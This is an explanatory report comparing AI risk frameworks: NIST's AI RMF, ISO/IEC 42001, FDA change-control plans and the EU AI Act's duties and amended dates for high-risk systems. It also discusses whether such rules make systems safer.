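An organisation doesn't have to invent its own list of requirements. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 for voluntary use. It describes trustworthy AI by seven characteristics:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

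The framework groups the work into four functions. An organisation sets policies and responsibilities under *Govern*, describes the use and its risks under *Map*, tests and tracks those risks under *Measure*, and decides what to do about them under *Manage*. Standard Intelligence, a vendor, recommends using these functions for the continuous risk management that EU law requires. NIST leaves it to each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable, so two hospitals could both follow the framework and reach opposite decisions about the same alarm.

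ISO/IEC 42001, a standard from 2023, sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews that an organisation uses to control its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets these requirements. The certificate is useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier has a process for correcting faults, but it is not a test result for any particular model.

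In the US, a change to an approved AI medical device normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan for such changes, called a *predetermined change control plan*, with the device. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that the plan contain a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new review, as long as it follows the protocol.

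Suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm wants to retune it for each hospital. Its plan could say which records it will use, keep the test patients separate from the training patients, and require the retuned alarm to catch at least as many cases as before in every age group. If the retuned alarm fails, the hospital keeps the old version. If the maker later wants to use the alarm for children, it has to go back to the FDA. Such a plan answers part of the complaint about models that change after approval, but it covers only changes the maker foresaw.

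### The duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is law, and its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, so a tool like Smart Check would probably count. AI in products that other EU laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices, can also be high-risk. Most duties fall on the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, rather than on the *deployer*, which uses it. A city that builds and uses its own welfare tool is both provider and deployer.

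**Article 9** requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, starting with those it can reasonably foresee, and to test the system before release. The tests must use metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, according to the copy of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9*, which was made before the 2026 amendment. This rule is useful because a team that picks the threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that its system meets.

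The current text of **Article 10**, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also suit the place and the people the system is for. The provider has to examine where the data came from, how staff labelled them, what they are supposed to measure, what is missing and what biases could harm people. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its test data.

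Checking for bias can require sensitive data, such as ethnicity, which European data protection law restricts. The original Article 10 let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose under strict conditions. The amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also extends the legal basis for this kind of processing.

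**Article 12** requires a high-risk system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what happened. **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum review time, so a city could provide an override button and still give caseworkers only 96 seconds per case. **Article 15** requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The dangers it covers include poisoned training data and, for systems that keep learning, feedback loops.

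Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse experience from the system's use, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance with a template for the plan, according to a page on the amended *Article 72*.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no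 later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete.

The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before the investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A team should therefore save the faulty version before it starts experimenting. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because the EU's medical device rules already require reports of deaths and injuries.

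### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the EU's duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July. Articles 9, 10, 12, 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these dates are fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. The duties have hardly changed, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the delay as extra time to prepare.

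Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, which the EU did not postpone, so artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for incident reporting. But it is unclear whom the duty binds at present, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed. A cautious provider would start reporting now, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that the provider doesn't have to until December 2027.

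The Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. This could discourage improvements, since a company with an old recruitment tool may prefer to leave a known weakness alone if redesigning the tool would make it subject to all the Act's duties. The rule for systems that have been through the Act's assessment is more sensible, because a change that the provider planned and had assessed at the start does not count as a "substantial modification". This is close to the FDA's approach.

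Companies also lack most of the standards for how to comply. Authorities presume that a provider meets a duty if it follows the corresponding *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's timeline for the *AI Act*, updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for AI system providers. The rest were still under development, including EN 18228, which VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) describes as the standard for Article 9.

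### How much weight each framework gives to data

The following table is a simplification, since each framework has many more provisions:

| | NIST framework | EU AI Act | ISO/IEC 42001 | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Document how the organisation collected and chose the data | Relevant, representative, as correct and complete as possible (Article 10) | Processes for data quality, origin and preparation | How the maker will collect data and keep test data separate |
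| Fairness | Evaluate bias and document the results | Find and reduce bias in the data (Article 10) | Assess effects on individuals and groups | Test on data that represent the intended patients |
| Testing | Before release and regularly afterwards | Against limits set beforehand (Article 9) | Document how the organisation tests its systems | Methods and pass marks for each planned change |
| Run-time control | Ability to override or switch off the system | Logs, human oversight, robustness (Articles 12, 14 and 15) | Event logs and rules for responsible use | Outside the plan |
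| Monitoring | A plan for after release | A plan for after release (Article 72) | Monitor systems in operation | Monitor the updated device where needed |
| Incident reporting | Inform those affected | To authorities within 15, 10 or 2 days (Article 73) | A plan for informing users | Separate FDA rules: deaths and serious injuries within 30 days |

Good data alone is not enough under any of the four. A provider that followed Article 10 perfectly would still have to comply with six of the articles described above. In the FDA's plans, data matter mainly for making a change and proving that it worked.

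The AI Act nevertheless goes into more detail about data than about most other subjects. Article 10 lists eight matters that data governance must cover, while Article 15 mostly requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. One reason may be that data are easier to regulate, since a data set stays the same while an inspector reads it. ISO/IEC 5259 also already offers measures of data quality, but nobody has a comparable measure of whether a caseworker is really exercising judgement.

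The Act's explicit duty to look for and reduce bias is in the article on data. Amsterdam did what that article requires, but the bias still reversed among real applicants. Article 9 also covers risks to fundamental rights from any source, and Article 72 requires monitoring. However, a provider with a limited budget will probably focus its fairness work on data, where the law describes that work in most detail.

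### Do such rules make systems safer?

The strongest reason for giving all companies the same duties is competition. A silent run takes months, and a company that pays for one loses customers to a rival that skips it. A law that requires everyone to test removes this disadvantage. Buyers gain too, because a small hospital can't force a large supplier to hand over its test results.

Incident reports could also close part of the information gap that Rao and colleagues describe. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, and the Commission could notice that isolated failures in many hospitals involve the same product.

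Critics reply that an organisation can produce all the required documents without making anything safer. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", where the safety case only confirms a decision somebody has already made. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* applies this warning to AI and discusses Greenblatt, who criticises AI safety cases and would rather developers concentrate on collecting evidence. The paper answers that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence, from the start of development.

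Vague wording makes empty compliance easier. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticized the definition of a serious incident for containing undefined or unclear terms. Suppose a city finds that its tool wrongly flags women 22% more often than men, as Amsterdam did. This might be a breach of fundamental rights that the city has to report within 15 days, or a statistical difference that it can study for another year. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for deciding which. The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft for consultation, on 26 September.

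The first finished standard covers how an organisation manages its work, not how well a model performs. This seems to support the critics, but poor management can itself be the hazard. At OpenAI, a procedure for passing on one team's early observations might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, provided staff followed it in practice.

There is little evidence on whether these frameworks and laws reduce harm. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so nobody can measure their effects. Careful organisations are more likely to sign up to voluntary frameworks, so a lower rate of harm among them would not prove that the frameworks were the cause. The review of DeepMind's safety case shows that outsiders can find serious gaps when a developer publishes its reasoning, but not that closing those gaps prevents harm.

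Waymo's recall suggests that a legal duty can help expose a safety problem even if it doesn't prevent it. Complying with the recall rules did not stop the company's cars from passing school buses. But the report that US law requires put Waymo's explanation and its dates on the public record, so outsiders could see that violations had continued after the repair.

The AI Act's effects will be hard to measure even after December 2027. The number of reported incidents will rise once providers have to report them, whether or not systems cause more harm. Old systems that the duties don't cover will be a poor comparison group because they will differ from new ones in age, technology and use. Inspectors could get more reliable evidence by testing a random sample of deployed systems in the same way before and after the duties take effect. For the uses in Annex III, they would have to finish the first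 tests before 2 December 2027.
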